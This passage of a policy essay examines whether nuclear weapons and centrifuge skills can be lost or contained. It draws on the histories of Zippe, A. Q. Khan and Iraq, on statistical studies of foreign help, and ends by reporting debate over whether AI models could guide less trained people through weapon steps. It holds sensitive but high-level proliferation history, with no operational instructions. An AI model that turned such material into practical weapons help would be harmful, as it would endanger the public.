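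He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from research on how technologies are phased out. In weak decline, people stop making or using something but the other parts of the system remain, so restarting can be fairly easy. In strong decline, the materials are gone, the people with the skill have left or died, and the law may forbid part of the work. The system could still come back, but only with great difficulty.

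Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s, when the nuclear weapons complex began to deteriorate although no government had decided to disarm. Senior officials lost interest after the Cold War, and ambitious officers had less reason to make a career in nuclear forces. Safety and environmental problems closed factories. The closure of the Rocky Flats plant left the government little choice but to stop producing the W88 warhead, and officials estimated that re-establishing the plant's capabilities elsewhere would take at least twelve years. The Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee stopped processing uranium components in 1994 after breaking safety rules and did not restart until the late 1990s. Ritchie argues that an arsenal needs continual work to maintain, even under a government that wants one. The system would probably deteriorate much faster under a government that had given up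 the weapons.

But the American decline was weak, and the government largely reversed it after deciding to pay. This shows how much an arsenal depends on political will, but not how a weapons complex would fare after a few decades without it. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has disarmed, though South Africa comes closest.

The opposing view, as Foreign Policy In Focus summarizes it, is that a former weapons state under sufficient threat can restart its production lines. This view underlies weaponless deterrence, a policy devised by some strategists in which disarmed states deter one another by staying able to rearm. Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, doubted in 2010 that this would work. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that rebuilding existing American warheads quickly and reliably, with a workforce that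 had never built or tested one, "might scarcely be possible at all".

Ritchie and his opponents disagree less than they seem to, because he concedes that a state determined to rearm whatever the time, difficulty and cost would probably succeed. The two sides often have different weapons in mind. A simple fission bomb dropped from an aircraft would be much easier to recreate than a hydrogen warhead small enough for a long-range missile. Nobody knows how little skill the simplest weapon would need. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a group with fissile material could make a crude one with readily available equipment. He later co-wrote a more cautious assessment, which stressed how many kinds of specialist the work would require.

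A state that had dismantled its factories would also have to build new ones. GAO reported in 2026 that NNSA had 28 major construction projects in design or under way, at a total cost of more than $30 billion. Between 2023 and June 2025, cumulative overruns on the projects already under construction rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, and their combined delay rose from 9 years to 30. Large public projects often run late, so these figures are not evidence of lost weapons skill. But they suggest that a disarmed state that still had its experts could spend years rebuilding plants before those experts could use them.

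### The work that a ban leaves in place

Sims's exception and the American record together suggest that the uninvention argument needs another premise, that no permitted work keeps the relevant skills alive. A ban on making something does not stop people practising the same skills in work that the ban permits. This holds for any ban, whether on weapons or on advanced AI. But the permitted work must be close enough to the banned work to preserve them. Stewardship appears to have kept up much of the understanding needed to maintain warheads, but not the ability to run a full test on schedule, although the government was paying for both.

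Much related work would remain lawful after nuclear disarmament. Reactor engineers study how neutrons behave in fissile material, and like weapons designers they combine theory, experiments and computer models. Other specialists shape explosions for anti-tank weapons, mining and metalworking. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the first bomb programmes drew on such people. James Tuck had worked on armour-piercing charges in Britain before he went to Los Alamos, and Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design, had done wartime research on chemical explosives. A country that gave up its warheads but kept its reactors and conventional arms industry would still have some of the people who could teach the skills needed to build nuclear weapons again.

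For this reason, Ritchie places limiting or even eliminating nuclear fuel plants and power reactors near the far end of his scale of irreversibility. He doesn't claim lasting disarmament requires these measures. They would conflict with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which guarantees its members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and with the case for replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power.

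Letting the related skills fade would also reduce safety. Buffett describes a sharp fall in the number of nuclear science students in Germany after the country decided to phase out nuclear power. Its radiation protection office was short of experts but still had to ensure that the remaining reactors ran safely until the last one closed.

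## How centrifuge skills travelled with people

A state that lacks a skill can bring in people who have it, or people able enough to develop it. The Soviet Union did this by force at the end of the Second World War. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, writes that about forty Soviet atomic scientists followed the army into Germany in 1945, when the only Soviet atomic laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff. An engineer sent to inspect German missile equipment had instructions to list the machines and not let "intellectual achievements" distract him. The atomic teams, however, also collected documents and scientists, which they valued at least as highly as machines.

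Several groups of Germans and Austrians went to Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, to look for ways to separate uranium isotopes. Max Steenbeck, a former director at the engineering company Siemens, led the group that studied the centrifuge. He had got out of a prison camp by writing to the Soviet secret police about his scientific background. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who had done radar and aircraft research during the war, came from another camp in the summer of 1946 and took charge of the experiments.

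Neither captive had worked on centrifuges before, according to Bernstein's *Where Those Reactors and Centrifuges Came From*. The Soviet Union had some experience of its own, but the machine that Fritz Lange, a German physicist working there, tested in 1940 weighed nearly a ton, and the work had lapsed. The captives acquired their centrifuge skills near Sukhumi, in a group that grew to between 60 and 100 Germans and Russians.

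Experiments began at the end of 1946. In March 1948 Steenbeck came back from Moscow with a warning that the project would end unless his group could separate uranium by 1 April. Zippe tried to make the machine as simple as possible while a colleague pursued a more elaborate design, and both versions worked on 21 March.

In 1952 development moved to a factory in Leningrad. Zippe went too and, according to Oleynikov, experimented there with Soviet colleagues for two more years. Sinjov, the Soviet engineer whose team took over the machine, later wrote that the German design had been impractical and that his team had made all the remaining improvements. If Sinjov was even partly right, the skill Zippe later took west included things he had learned from Soviet engineers.

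Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports an estimate that German work on centrifuges and other nuclear technology brought the Soviet weapons programme forward by perhaps five to ten years, but the centrifuge cannot have contributed much to that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and one containing uranium in 1951, but it did not build a prototype centrifuge plant until 1957. Until then it enriched uranium mainly by gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium in gas form through porous membranes and uses far more electricity than centrifuges do.

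### Zippe's release

The Soviet government tried to let the German scientists' knowledge become outdated before they left. The CIA reported that all the Germans at Sukhumi stopped secret work in the autumn of 1952, and that the first group went home in March 1955 after a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years. Zippe, who had kept working on centrifuges in Leningrad, spent two years in a transit camp in Kiev.

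Few employers had as much control over departing staff as the Soviet state. Two German scientists at another Soviet laboratory declared a strike in 1948, and one of them got 25 years in the labour camps. Steenbeck still had some bargaining power. In 1950 he wrote twice to Lavrenty Beria, the police chief who ran the atomic project, proposing a centrifuge plant to finish the enrichment that the diffusion plant could not complete. Beria agreed to see him, and Steenbeck asked for contracts that specified when his people's work would end. Zippe signed his that November.

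Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, gives a friendlier account of the release in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, summarizing an article by R. Scott Kemp, who studies how countries acquired the machine. In this version, Zippe and his colleagues persuaded the Soviets to release them early and pay them in return for help selling centrifuges in Europe. Both accounts date the release to 1956.

The Soviet authorities did not let Zippe take any documents, but Bernstein writes that Zippe still reconstructed his work and began consulting for companies interested in centrifuges, including the German firm Degussa. The cooling-off period failed because the rest of the world had not caught up in the meantime. The United States had led the field before the war but dropped centrifuges during the Manhattan Project, and Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, writes that it continued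 to consider them inferior to its diffusion plants. Zippe learned how far ahead his group had been at a conference in 1957.

Zippe then filed for a patent. Oleynikov says Zippe had the consent of the Soviet representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a new body that promoted and inspected civil nuclear work. In a 1991 book, Sinjov accused Zippe of borrowing Soviet ideas. He said the Soviet Union had not protested at the patent because it wanted to hide that it had the technology.

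From the late 1940s Britain and the United States ran a programme to identify German scientists in the Soviet project and find out when they would return. The programme was codenamed DRAGON, and a report published by the National Security Archive refers to one of the scientists by that name. In June 1955 the CIA wrote up its interview with a returned prisoner, apparently a skilled machinist, who had worked near Sukhumi in the late 1940s. He supplied a diagram of a centrifuge and a list of staff, which included Zippe under the wrong first name. But he had seen little progress, and he repeated a colleague's remark that no one should expect industry ever to use the machine.

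A reader of that report would have had a drawing but good reason to ignore it. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge of American nuclear weapons and nuclear power, brought Zippe to Washington early in 1957 for a full briefing. Zippe had stayed until the machine worked, and officials could question him. He described a machine that ran reliably without crashing and was far simpler than any in progress in the United States or Germany.

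Other governments also understood that they needed to reach the people who had centrifuge skills. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, recounts that in 1954 Brazil sent three chemists to West Germany to learn from Wilhelm Groth, who was building centrifuges at the University of Bonn. Brazil kept the visit secret because it broke occupation law. It remains unknown what the chemists learned or whether anybody intercepted them. Brazil also asked openly to buy three machines from a German company, but the occupying powers refused on American advice. The refusal only delayed the purchase, and Brazil had bought several machines by 1960.

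### Virginia and the Union Carbide cascade

In 1958 the AEC recruited Zippe to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. Jesse Beams had been building fast centrifuges there since the 1930s, and in 1941 he and his colleagues had used one to separate uranium isotopes. At that stage the centrifuge was receiving nearly four times as much American funding as gaseous diffusion. But Beams never got his machines to run reliably enough, and the Manhattan Project abandoned them in 1944.

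Steenbeck and Zippe's changes were modest. Wellerstein calls them "clever, but hardly revolutionary" and says they involved no special materials and no secret as such. Kemp traces them to engineering solutions that already existed when Beams was working, most of them from around 1900. Most of what Zippe brought to Virginia could therefore be put into words, and someone who knew the changes could explain them in a page. But Beams had worked on the problem for years without finding them, although every piece was available to him. Zippe's group had spent years trying out many possible arrangements, so he knew which worked, and knew it well enough to build the machine again without his notes.

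Zippe recorded much of his knowledge in progress reports from Virginia, which included diagrams and photographs. The reports seem to have been unclassified from the start, and the Department of Energy later put them online. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Zippe and Beams also exchanged information freely with Degussa and the West German atomic ministry as well as the AEC. The first transfer of the design to the United States had required Zippe in person, but the second could use his reports.

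The AEC then set up something close to a test of what a well-equipped newcomer could do. In 1960 it paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, part of the firm that managed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to build fast centrifuges and connect them in a working cascade. It wanted to know whether centrifuges would add to the "Nth power problem", the same worry that led Livermore four years later to ask young physicists to design, but not build, a bomb.

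According to Kemp's account, which the National Security Archive quotes, a team of no more than 15 people "mastered the technical difficulties of the centrifuge", learned to make every component themselves, and ran a cascade at 80 per cent efficiency, all within 15 months.

The team started from the Soviet design that Zippe had rebuilt, and had access to the Virginia reports. They could also have learned from Zippe or Beams in person, since both had worked for the same agency just before the project. So this case cannot show that reports alone were enough. The cascade is better evidence that the team could work things out independently. In February 1960 Union Carbide's analysts had found no sign that anybody had run even two connected centrifuges, and they evidently did not know about the Soviet prototype plant. They regarded the cascade as a problem of "plant design and process control",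 which a company like theirs was well placed to solve.

The difficulty of separating what a team reads from what it hears also arose between allies. British and American centrifuge teams met during the 1960s, and the historian of science John Krige has studied their face-to-face exchanges. He calls the result "hybrid knowledge" and describes the gas centrifuge of that decade as a transnational co-production. If two teams have worked on a problem together, a list of the papers they exchanged will not show which ideas came from whom. Neither side can give back what it learned in conversation, even if the two governments later disagree about who may share the machine with a third country.

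### Union Carbide's estimates

In February 1960, Union Carbide's analysts estimated how long three classes of country would need to produce weapons material by centrifuge. They revised the estimates in March 1964, using what the company had learned from its own project. A summary that the AEC sent to the White House in 1965 gave the new estimates in two versions, one for countries that had some "technical knowledge" of American developments.

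| Class of country, with examples from 1964 | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industrial (Sweden, Japan, West Germany) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Brazil, India, Israel) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Least industrial (Egypt, Peru, Pakistan) | 8 years, with help from an advanced country | Could not do it | About 9 years, with technical advisers and imported equipment |

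In the 1964 figures, knowledge of American work cuts the time an advanced country needs from eight years to five. It cuts an intermediate country's time from nine years to seven, which widens the gap between them from one year to two, and the intermediate country would also have to import some equipment. So the analysts expected information to help most where there was already an industry able to use it. A country in the least industrial class needed advisers, knowledge and imports together, and even then took nine years, as long as an intermediate country without that knowledge.

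The eight years estimated for an unaided Sweden covered more work than the 15 months taken by the company's own team. The team started with a working machine and only had to run a cascade, while the estimates covered everything up to a plant that could secretly make enough uranium for a weapon. The 1960 figures are all close to the 1964 figures for countries with knowledge of American work. Perhaps the earlier analysts assumed that countries had this knowledge, since the Virginia reports were then open to anyone.

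All of these figures are forecasts, and they do not show how much of the saving depends on people. The estimate is the same whether a country gets its "technical knowledge" of American developments from a stolen report, a published one or a former employee. Advisers are a separate requirement only for the least industrial class, where they are combined with knowledge and equipment, so nobody can work out how much of the saving came from the advisers alone.

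The analysts thought secrecy had some value, but other officials doubted it could last long. In 1960, one AEC official thought that 20 to 30 countries already had the skills to develop the technology. Kemp (2014) studied the programmes of twenty countries in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* and argued that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help.

### A. Q. Khan

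A 1964 study listed Pakistan as one of three examples of the least industrial class of countries. Pakistan decided to develop nuclear weapons in 1972, the same year that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist living in Europe, got a job in the Dutch centrifuge programme.

The programme had a direct link with Zippe. Degussa's centrifuge work had passed to a German state company in 1964 and from there into the German share of Urenco, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Back to the future* traces the basic Russian, American and European designs to Zippe's influence. Khan reached Urenco's designs through his employer, a contractor that Nuclear Engineering International identifies as the Physics Dynamic Research Laboratory, known by its Dutch initials as FDO. FDO worked for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco. Bernstein mistakenly writes that Khan joined Urenco's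 Dutch branch.

Facility controls were in place when Khan saw classified centrifuge design documents in 1974. In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had reached what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement" to classify centrifuge work, and the Dutch government had set up a secrecy regime to carry it out. An AEC task force cited by Burr found that by late 1966 only 495 Americans had ever held a clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons.

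Khan's job gave him access to the information these controls were meant to protect. He was fluent in Dutch and German, and his task was to translate the German centrifuge plans into Dutch. He had to read the plans in full and understand them, so the work gave him what a spy would have wanted. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that UCN let Khan see a wealth of data on one German machine because it was "in a hurry" to set that machine up in the Netherlands. Labels on the drawings offered little protection once the company had decided that he needed to see them.

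A. Q. Khan left for Pakistan in 1975. By Bernstein's account, he was answering an appeal that Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, made to scientists abroad after India's nuclear test the year before.

The drawings are the best-documented part of what Khan took with him. A Dutch government investigation that ran from 1975 to 1980 concluded that Pakistan had obtained the design of one Dutch centrifuge and copied it. But when the IAEA and Western governments examined the enrichment programmes of Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004, they found evidence that Khan, who had passed the technology on to both countries, had obtained design information for several Urenco machines. The Dutch investigators could look for missing papers and question his colleagues, but they could not establish everything he had read or copied.

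From working in the industry, he also knew which firms could supply the precise equipment and good materials that centrifuge parts need. This was explicit knowledge that he could have written on a few sheets of paper, but it was valuable to a country that had to buy most of what it needed.

The third thing was experience. In about three years he had become familiar with both the Dutch and the German versions of the machine and had learned from some of the engineers who pioneered them. This would have helped him judge what to buy and whom to hire. It is harder to say how much else it helped him do. Like the British who came home from Los Alamos, he knew best what he had worked on himself, and as a metallurgist and translator at an engineering contractor he probably had little practice in running an enrichment plant.

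Burr stresses that espionage "was not enough" and that Pakistan had other sources of information on centrifuges. Khan and his associates used secret purchasing networks to get dual-use equipment, which has both civil and military applications. They then had to produce centrifuges that worked and run them as cascades. Pakistan had begun building such a network before Khan came home, sending agents to its embassies because it lacked both expertise and technology.

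Within a few years Pakistan had used its purchases to set up a secret plant at Kahuta. The analysts' nine-year forecast was for having enough uranium for a weapon, which takes longer than setting up a plant, so the two periods are not directly comparable. Pakistan got Khan and the drawings on the same day, and nobody can say how it would have done with only one of them.

The National Security Archive judged that the American response was half-hearted because the US government had other Cold War priorities. In the second half of the 1970s, the Dutch government looked for weaknesses in the security of its centrifuge programme and made changes. In 2004, after Khan's deals with Iran, Libya and North Korea had come to light, a later Dutch government said the programme needed further adjustments, particularly over the "need to know", the principle that people should see only what their work requires.

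### German engineers and Iraq

The other countries in Urenco did not apply the Dutch lesson. Iraq probably began its centrifuge programme in the early 1980s, and its purchasing agents' activities across Europe made intelligence analysts suspicious. The full extent of the programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council empowered inspectors to search the country.

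Inspectors discovered that Iraq had drawn on the same source as Pakistan. At least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German company that worked in partnership with Urenco, had helped with key parts of the design. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the experts gave Iraq blueprints and know-how for an early German machine, and an almost complete set of blueprints for a much more advanced one. Inspectors found drawings with the markings of Uranit, the German partner in Urenco. The IAEA also concluded that Iraqi spies had penetrated Interatom, another German firm, and might have obtained plans for a cascade.

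Khan had been a foreigner who took a job, learned what he could and went home, whereas the MAN experts were insiders in a European company who took their knowledge to a foreign customer. Screening recruits by nationality might have stopped Khan, but it would not have stopped them. The experts could answer questions when the Iraqi engineers got stuck, but they also supplied drawings, so this case cannot show whether the advice or the drawings mattered more.

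It is also unclear how far their help would have taken Iraq. Iraq planned to have a cascade of 500 machines running in 1996, but the war and the inspections ended the programme first. It planned to use the early German design even though it had blueprints for the advanced one, which suggests that it knew its own limits.

Urenco fully reviewed its security in the 1990s. People at the company and IAEA officials who knew the results said the review found no evidence that any of Urenco's own staff had passed technology to outsiders. This finding offers limited reassurance, because Khan had worked for a contractor and the engineers who helped Iraq had worked for a partner company. Urenco tightened its internal controls considerably and severely restricted access by third parties, especially consultants and contractors. The restrictions would reduce the number of outsiders who learned its future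 designs, but they could not remove the knowledge of people who had already learned the older ones. Both Pakistan's copy and Iraq's plan had relied on designs from Urenco's early years.

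## What the recipient must supply itself

Pakistan and Iraq both had Urenco designs and help from people who had worked with them, but neither could simply copy the machines and switch them on. To use an imported design, a country needs people who can read it, workshops that can make the parts, and a government that will keep paying while the first attempts fail. These domestic skills, industry and organisation make up its absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to use imported knowledge.

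Absorptive capacity complicates any plan to contain a technology by retaining its experts, because a country with very little of it can do little with a departing expert and a country with a great deal may not need one.

### Libya's centrifuges and Pakistan's bomb design

Libya had money and a willing supplier in A. Q. Khan's network, which began helping it in 1997 and, according to Dennis, apparently promised a turnkey system for producing nuclear weapons, including the means to machine the uranium or plutonium. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that in 2000 Libya switched to a more advanced centrifuge and ordered parts for 10,000 machines, and that the parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002.

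Dennis finds it unclear who in Libya could have used such a system. Muammar Gaddafi's government had already bought sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in its armed forces could operate. Khan would have had to supply the people too, in effect by opening a branch of the Pakistani weapons complex. Libya would have depended on him for every skill. Khan said that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". The political scientist Alexander Montgomery quotes this remark as evidence in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. However, Khan had a motive to play down how much he had helped them.

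Libya may not have been trying very hard. Montgomery suggests that its leaders may have wanted the programme as a bargaining chip as much as anything else. Libya also had little time. American and British intelligence knew about the shipments by 2000, and in 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, which the authorities intercepted. Libya agreed to give up the programme, so the case shows that it could not use its purchases quickly, but not what its engineers might have learned in ten years.

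Pakistan was much better prepared. Dennis writes that, if news reports are trustworthy, China gave it blueprints for a bomb in 1982 and enough highly enriched uranium for two. He thinks the gift did little to speed up the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the device and reinvent the tacit knowledge behind it.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig draws the opposite lesson in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). Citing a book about Khan's network, he says that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing this type of weapon without the Chinese plans. He says China helped from 1981 to 1986 and also provided enrichment technology. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working. By his account, Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon in 1990.

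The eight years between the gift and the first weapon seem to favour Dennis, especially if the Chinese uranium meant Pakistan did not have to wait for its own. But the government may have had political reasons for going slowly, and it did not test a weapon until 1998. Neither writer can say how long the work would have taken without the design. Both could be partly right, since a proven design can save engineers from a dead end without teaching them how to make the parts. The Chinese technicians complicate the question further, because Pakistan received teachers as well as drawings, at least for enrichment.

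A country's technical weaknesses can also mislead outside observers. During the 1980s Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium before settling on electromagnetic separation, using the kind of machine Ernest Lawrence had built for the Manhattan Project. Dennis writes that intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's level of skill, expecting it to start where other states had left off. Iraq instead chose an old method that its engineers thought they could manage.

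### Four stages at which a transfer can fail

Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages, each with different obstacles. Acquiring the technology is only the first. He uses the Khan network as his example because it looks like the case where a transfer was most likely to succeed.

| Stage | What happens | What can get in the way | Example from the Khan network |
|---|---|---|---|
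| Diffusion | A new user gains access to the technology | Export controls, computer security, monitoring, sabotage | Customers used the same parts, so investigators knew what to look for |
| Adoption | The user puts it into production or wide use | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity, weak industry or organisation | The plans came without the designers' reasons for their choices |
| Integration | The user changes existing systems to fit it | Poor government, weak motives, no manufacturing at home | Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes competed with each other |
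| Stabilisation | Other states try to contain or reverse the spread | Arms control, stronger norms, confidence-building | Exposure of the network made it possible to strike deals |

Montgomery uses "absorption capacity" to mean money, the ability to focus and experiment, and a mature organisation. He treats a lack of it as one obstacle to adoption and lists industry and education separately. The broader definition of absorptive capacity covers all of these and much of what he puts under integration.

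Montgomery argues that Khan's theft slowed Pakistan down. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and his plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also didn't explain why the designers had chosen certain materials and dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge, but dropped it for Khan's and then had to change the rest of its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites an estimate by R. Scott Kemp that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average.

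The comparison is uneven. Khan's machine was more ambitious than the simple ones, and Pakistan had less industry than many of the countries that worked alone, so it might have needed more than two years even for a simple design. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that imported plans can lead a country to attempt a project that is too hard for it. Montgomery thinks Khan's customers wanted a shortcut because they lacked confidence in what they could make at home.

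He even calls the overall result a success for nonproliferation, since the network gave foreign intelligence agencies warning signs and information that later helped them sabotage Iran's enrichment. But the agencies got those benefits only because they had penetrated the network. An undetected supplier would have given them no such help, even if its customers were just as badly prepared.

What Khan's customers achieved depended heavily on the customer. North Korea also bought from him but did much better than Libya or Iran. It chose the better of Pakistan's two centrifuge designs and moved quickly to make the parts itself, probably succeeding by 2009. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poorly designed but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. Montgomery accepts that Khan's help probably added to North Korea's stockpile, although it did not bring forward the country's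 first nuclear test in 2006, which used plutonium.

### Kemp's history of centrifuge programmes

Kemp argues in his 2014 article on twenty countries that if countries working alone took only two years on average to build centrifuges, export controls and secrecy may not be what stops others. The article also drew on previously secret American and British studies. MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, gives the number of programmes as 21 and reports that his research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

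Kemp notes that the basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s. The manufacturing tools it needs were advanced when the United States designed its nonproliferation policy in the 1950s, but they have since become ordinary. He concludes that the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that nearly every state could now build the basic machine without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Other governments would find a secret programme extremely hard to detect. He therefore thinks institutions that focus on technology will be inadequate and that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

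About two-thirds of the programmes support the claim that countries can succeed without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could arguably match. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, and that several others could have done so. The two figures may differ because the first counts countries with modest resources and the second counts those without foreign help.

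These programmes also needed few people. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp as saying that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge had employed some 12,000 people. Kemp thought such a centrifuge plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Australia's centrifuge programme began with two engineers and had three to six researchers during its first three years, even fewer than the Union Carbide team.

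Programmes described as working "without foreign help" could still use foreign information. Zippe's Virginia reports were available to anyone, and Mahdi Obeidi, who directed Iraq's centrifuge programme, says he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list. Kemp's history therefore does not show that engineers invented the machine afresh, but it does show that they could often do without a teacher. This counts against the idea that centrifuge skill has to pass from person to person, at least for the simplest designs.

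The successful countries were also not a random sample. They included Sweden and Italy, which had strong engineering industries, and every country in the study had chosen to start a programme. Generalising from these cases to nearly every state requires a further assumption, which is hardest to justify for the poorest countries. The two-year average covers only the development of a centrifuge, not the construction of a plant or a bomb. Union Carbide's analysts had estimated that an unaided industrial country would need eight years to produce enough uranium for a weapon in secret.

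Kemp makes an important exception. A state must know how to run a research and development programme, and domestic political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He says export controls can make such weaknesses worse, but expects this to matter only for a small group of future programmes. He would keep controls for this reason, and because they help to limit the spread of more advanced centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb. Jenkins explains that controls also force a country to develop the technology itself and spend time solving the problems that come up. But Kemp told MIT News that controls half a century old "cannot possibly hold up forever".

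Kemp and Dennis both think that protection must come from politics in the end. Dennis calls the absence of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and wants governments to use the delay for diplomacy and economic pressure. Kemp's evidence suggests that, for a basic centrifuge, the delay has become short. Much of Dennis's evidence concerns the design of bombs in the 1940s and 1950s, when nobody could look up how others had done it. He also stresses that newcomers need both explicit and tacit knowledge in older fields such as metallurgy. As more countries train metallurgists and engineers, fewer of them will need someone who has already built the machine.

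Kemp does not expect the countries able to build a bomb to do so soon. Most of those that learned to make centrifuges stopped there. He attributes this to their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States, the lack of a serious threat, and the general disapproval of nuclear weapons. Jenkins counts only nine states that are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He says all but Iraq and Syria either chose to stop well short of a weapon or gave in to persuasion.

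### What the statistics of foreign help measure

Kemp's history leaves open whether help speeds up the countries that get it. Kroenig tested this statistically with data on every state from 1945 to 2000. He counted a state as having received "sensitive" assistance if a capable supplier state had ever helped it design or build a nuclear weapon, given it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or plutonium reprocessing plant that could produce such material. He required at least two sources to confirm each case. The twelve recipients on his list are China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea.

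He then estimated how assistance changed the risk that a state without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year, controlling for income, industry, military rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. Sensitive assistance made acquisition about eight times as likely, an increase of 711 per cent. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent. States that receive help may differ from others in ways that also make them more likely to acquire a bomb, so he repeated the analysis after matching recipients with similar states that had received none. The estimated increase then rose to more than 1,200 per cent.

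Kroenig's estimates are imprecise. By a rough calculation from his standard errors, the 711 per cent estimate is compatible with anything from about twice the risk to 28 times, and the estimate for countries with weapons programmes with anything from barely more risk to 17 times. Only nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and the full model has nine explanatory variables. The results held when Kroenig left out China, Israel and Pakistan in turn, but these were the only recipients to acquire nuclear weapons by 2000, so each test relied on two recipients that had acquired them.

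Nine of the twelve recipients did not have nuclear weapons by 2000, which fits Montgomery's view that sensitive transfers have had limited success. The other three did, a much larger share than the six among the 140 or so other countries in the data, which fits Kroenig's opposing view. That comparison overstates the effect of foreign help, because most of those other countries never tried to build a bomb.

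Kroenig also cites Egypt as an example of a country that failed because it could not find a supplier, and describes how the Soviet Union and China both refused to help it. But his own list includes French help to Egypt with plutonium reprocessing from 1980. Presumably he does not regard this help as substantial, but it makes Egypt a less convincing example.

In 2009 Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation and found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they faced security threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries receiving IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Kroenig's definition excludes most of this help, including scientific exchanges and the construction of research and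 power reactors.

The studies also measure different results. Starting a programme depends mostly on what a government wants, and a government that wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil nuclear help. In the studies by Fuhrmann, Brown and Kaplow, the wish for a weapon may therefore have caused the aid. Kroenig's analysis of countries that already had weapons programmes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because suppliers may choose the countries that look most likely to succeed. Matching can only adjust for measured differences.

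Montgomery argues that help may make little or no difference to an existing programme, because the states that seek it are often the least able to use it. In particular, governments built around one ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often but succeed less often, except for military regimes. Kroenig controls for how democratic a state is, but that does not capture this distinction.

Kroenig's data do not show that recipients were generally backward. He treats a country as industrialised if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. About three-quarters of his yearly observations of recipients met this test, compared with under a quarter of those of other countries. However, many of those other countries had no interest in the bomb, and Montgomery's claim is mainly about countries that wanted one.

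The two writers' views are closest on the role of industry. In Kroenig's results, an industrial base raised the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons about thirtyfold, much more than foreign help did. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, but in his published models he estimates the two effects separately and does not test whether help does more for countries with industry.

None of these figures separates the effect of moving people from the effect of supplying equipment, because suppliers that wanted their clients to succeed provided both. Kroenig's category combines buildings, uranium, designs and training. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel had only a small research reactor in 1958 and had assembled its first weapon by 1967. The Soviet Union sent China parts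 for its plants and trained its technicians.

### Whether a text or a machine can replace a teacher

The best evidence that a text can replace a teacher comes from trained engineers working on a simple centrifuge. AI models might make this possible for people with less training, since the models can answer questions and adapt explanations to the person asking. Montgomery is doubtful. He expects AI and other new technologies to face the same obstacles to adoption and integration as centrifuges did, and to help those who look for secret programmes as well as those who run them.

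Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, reply that general-purpose AI is different because it is already everywhere. A state would probably not need to develop its own skilled users, since companies and hobbyists would have produced them. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their models good at mathematics, coding and science, whether or not anybody intends them for weapons work. Allison and Herzog suggest that models may guide less experienced people through some of the steps, and that in the worst case they could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years.

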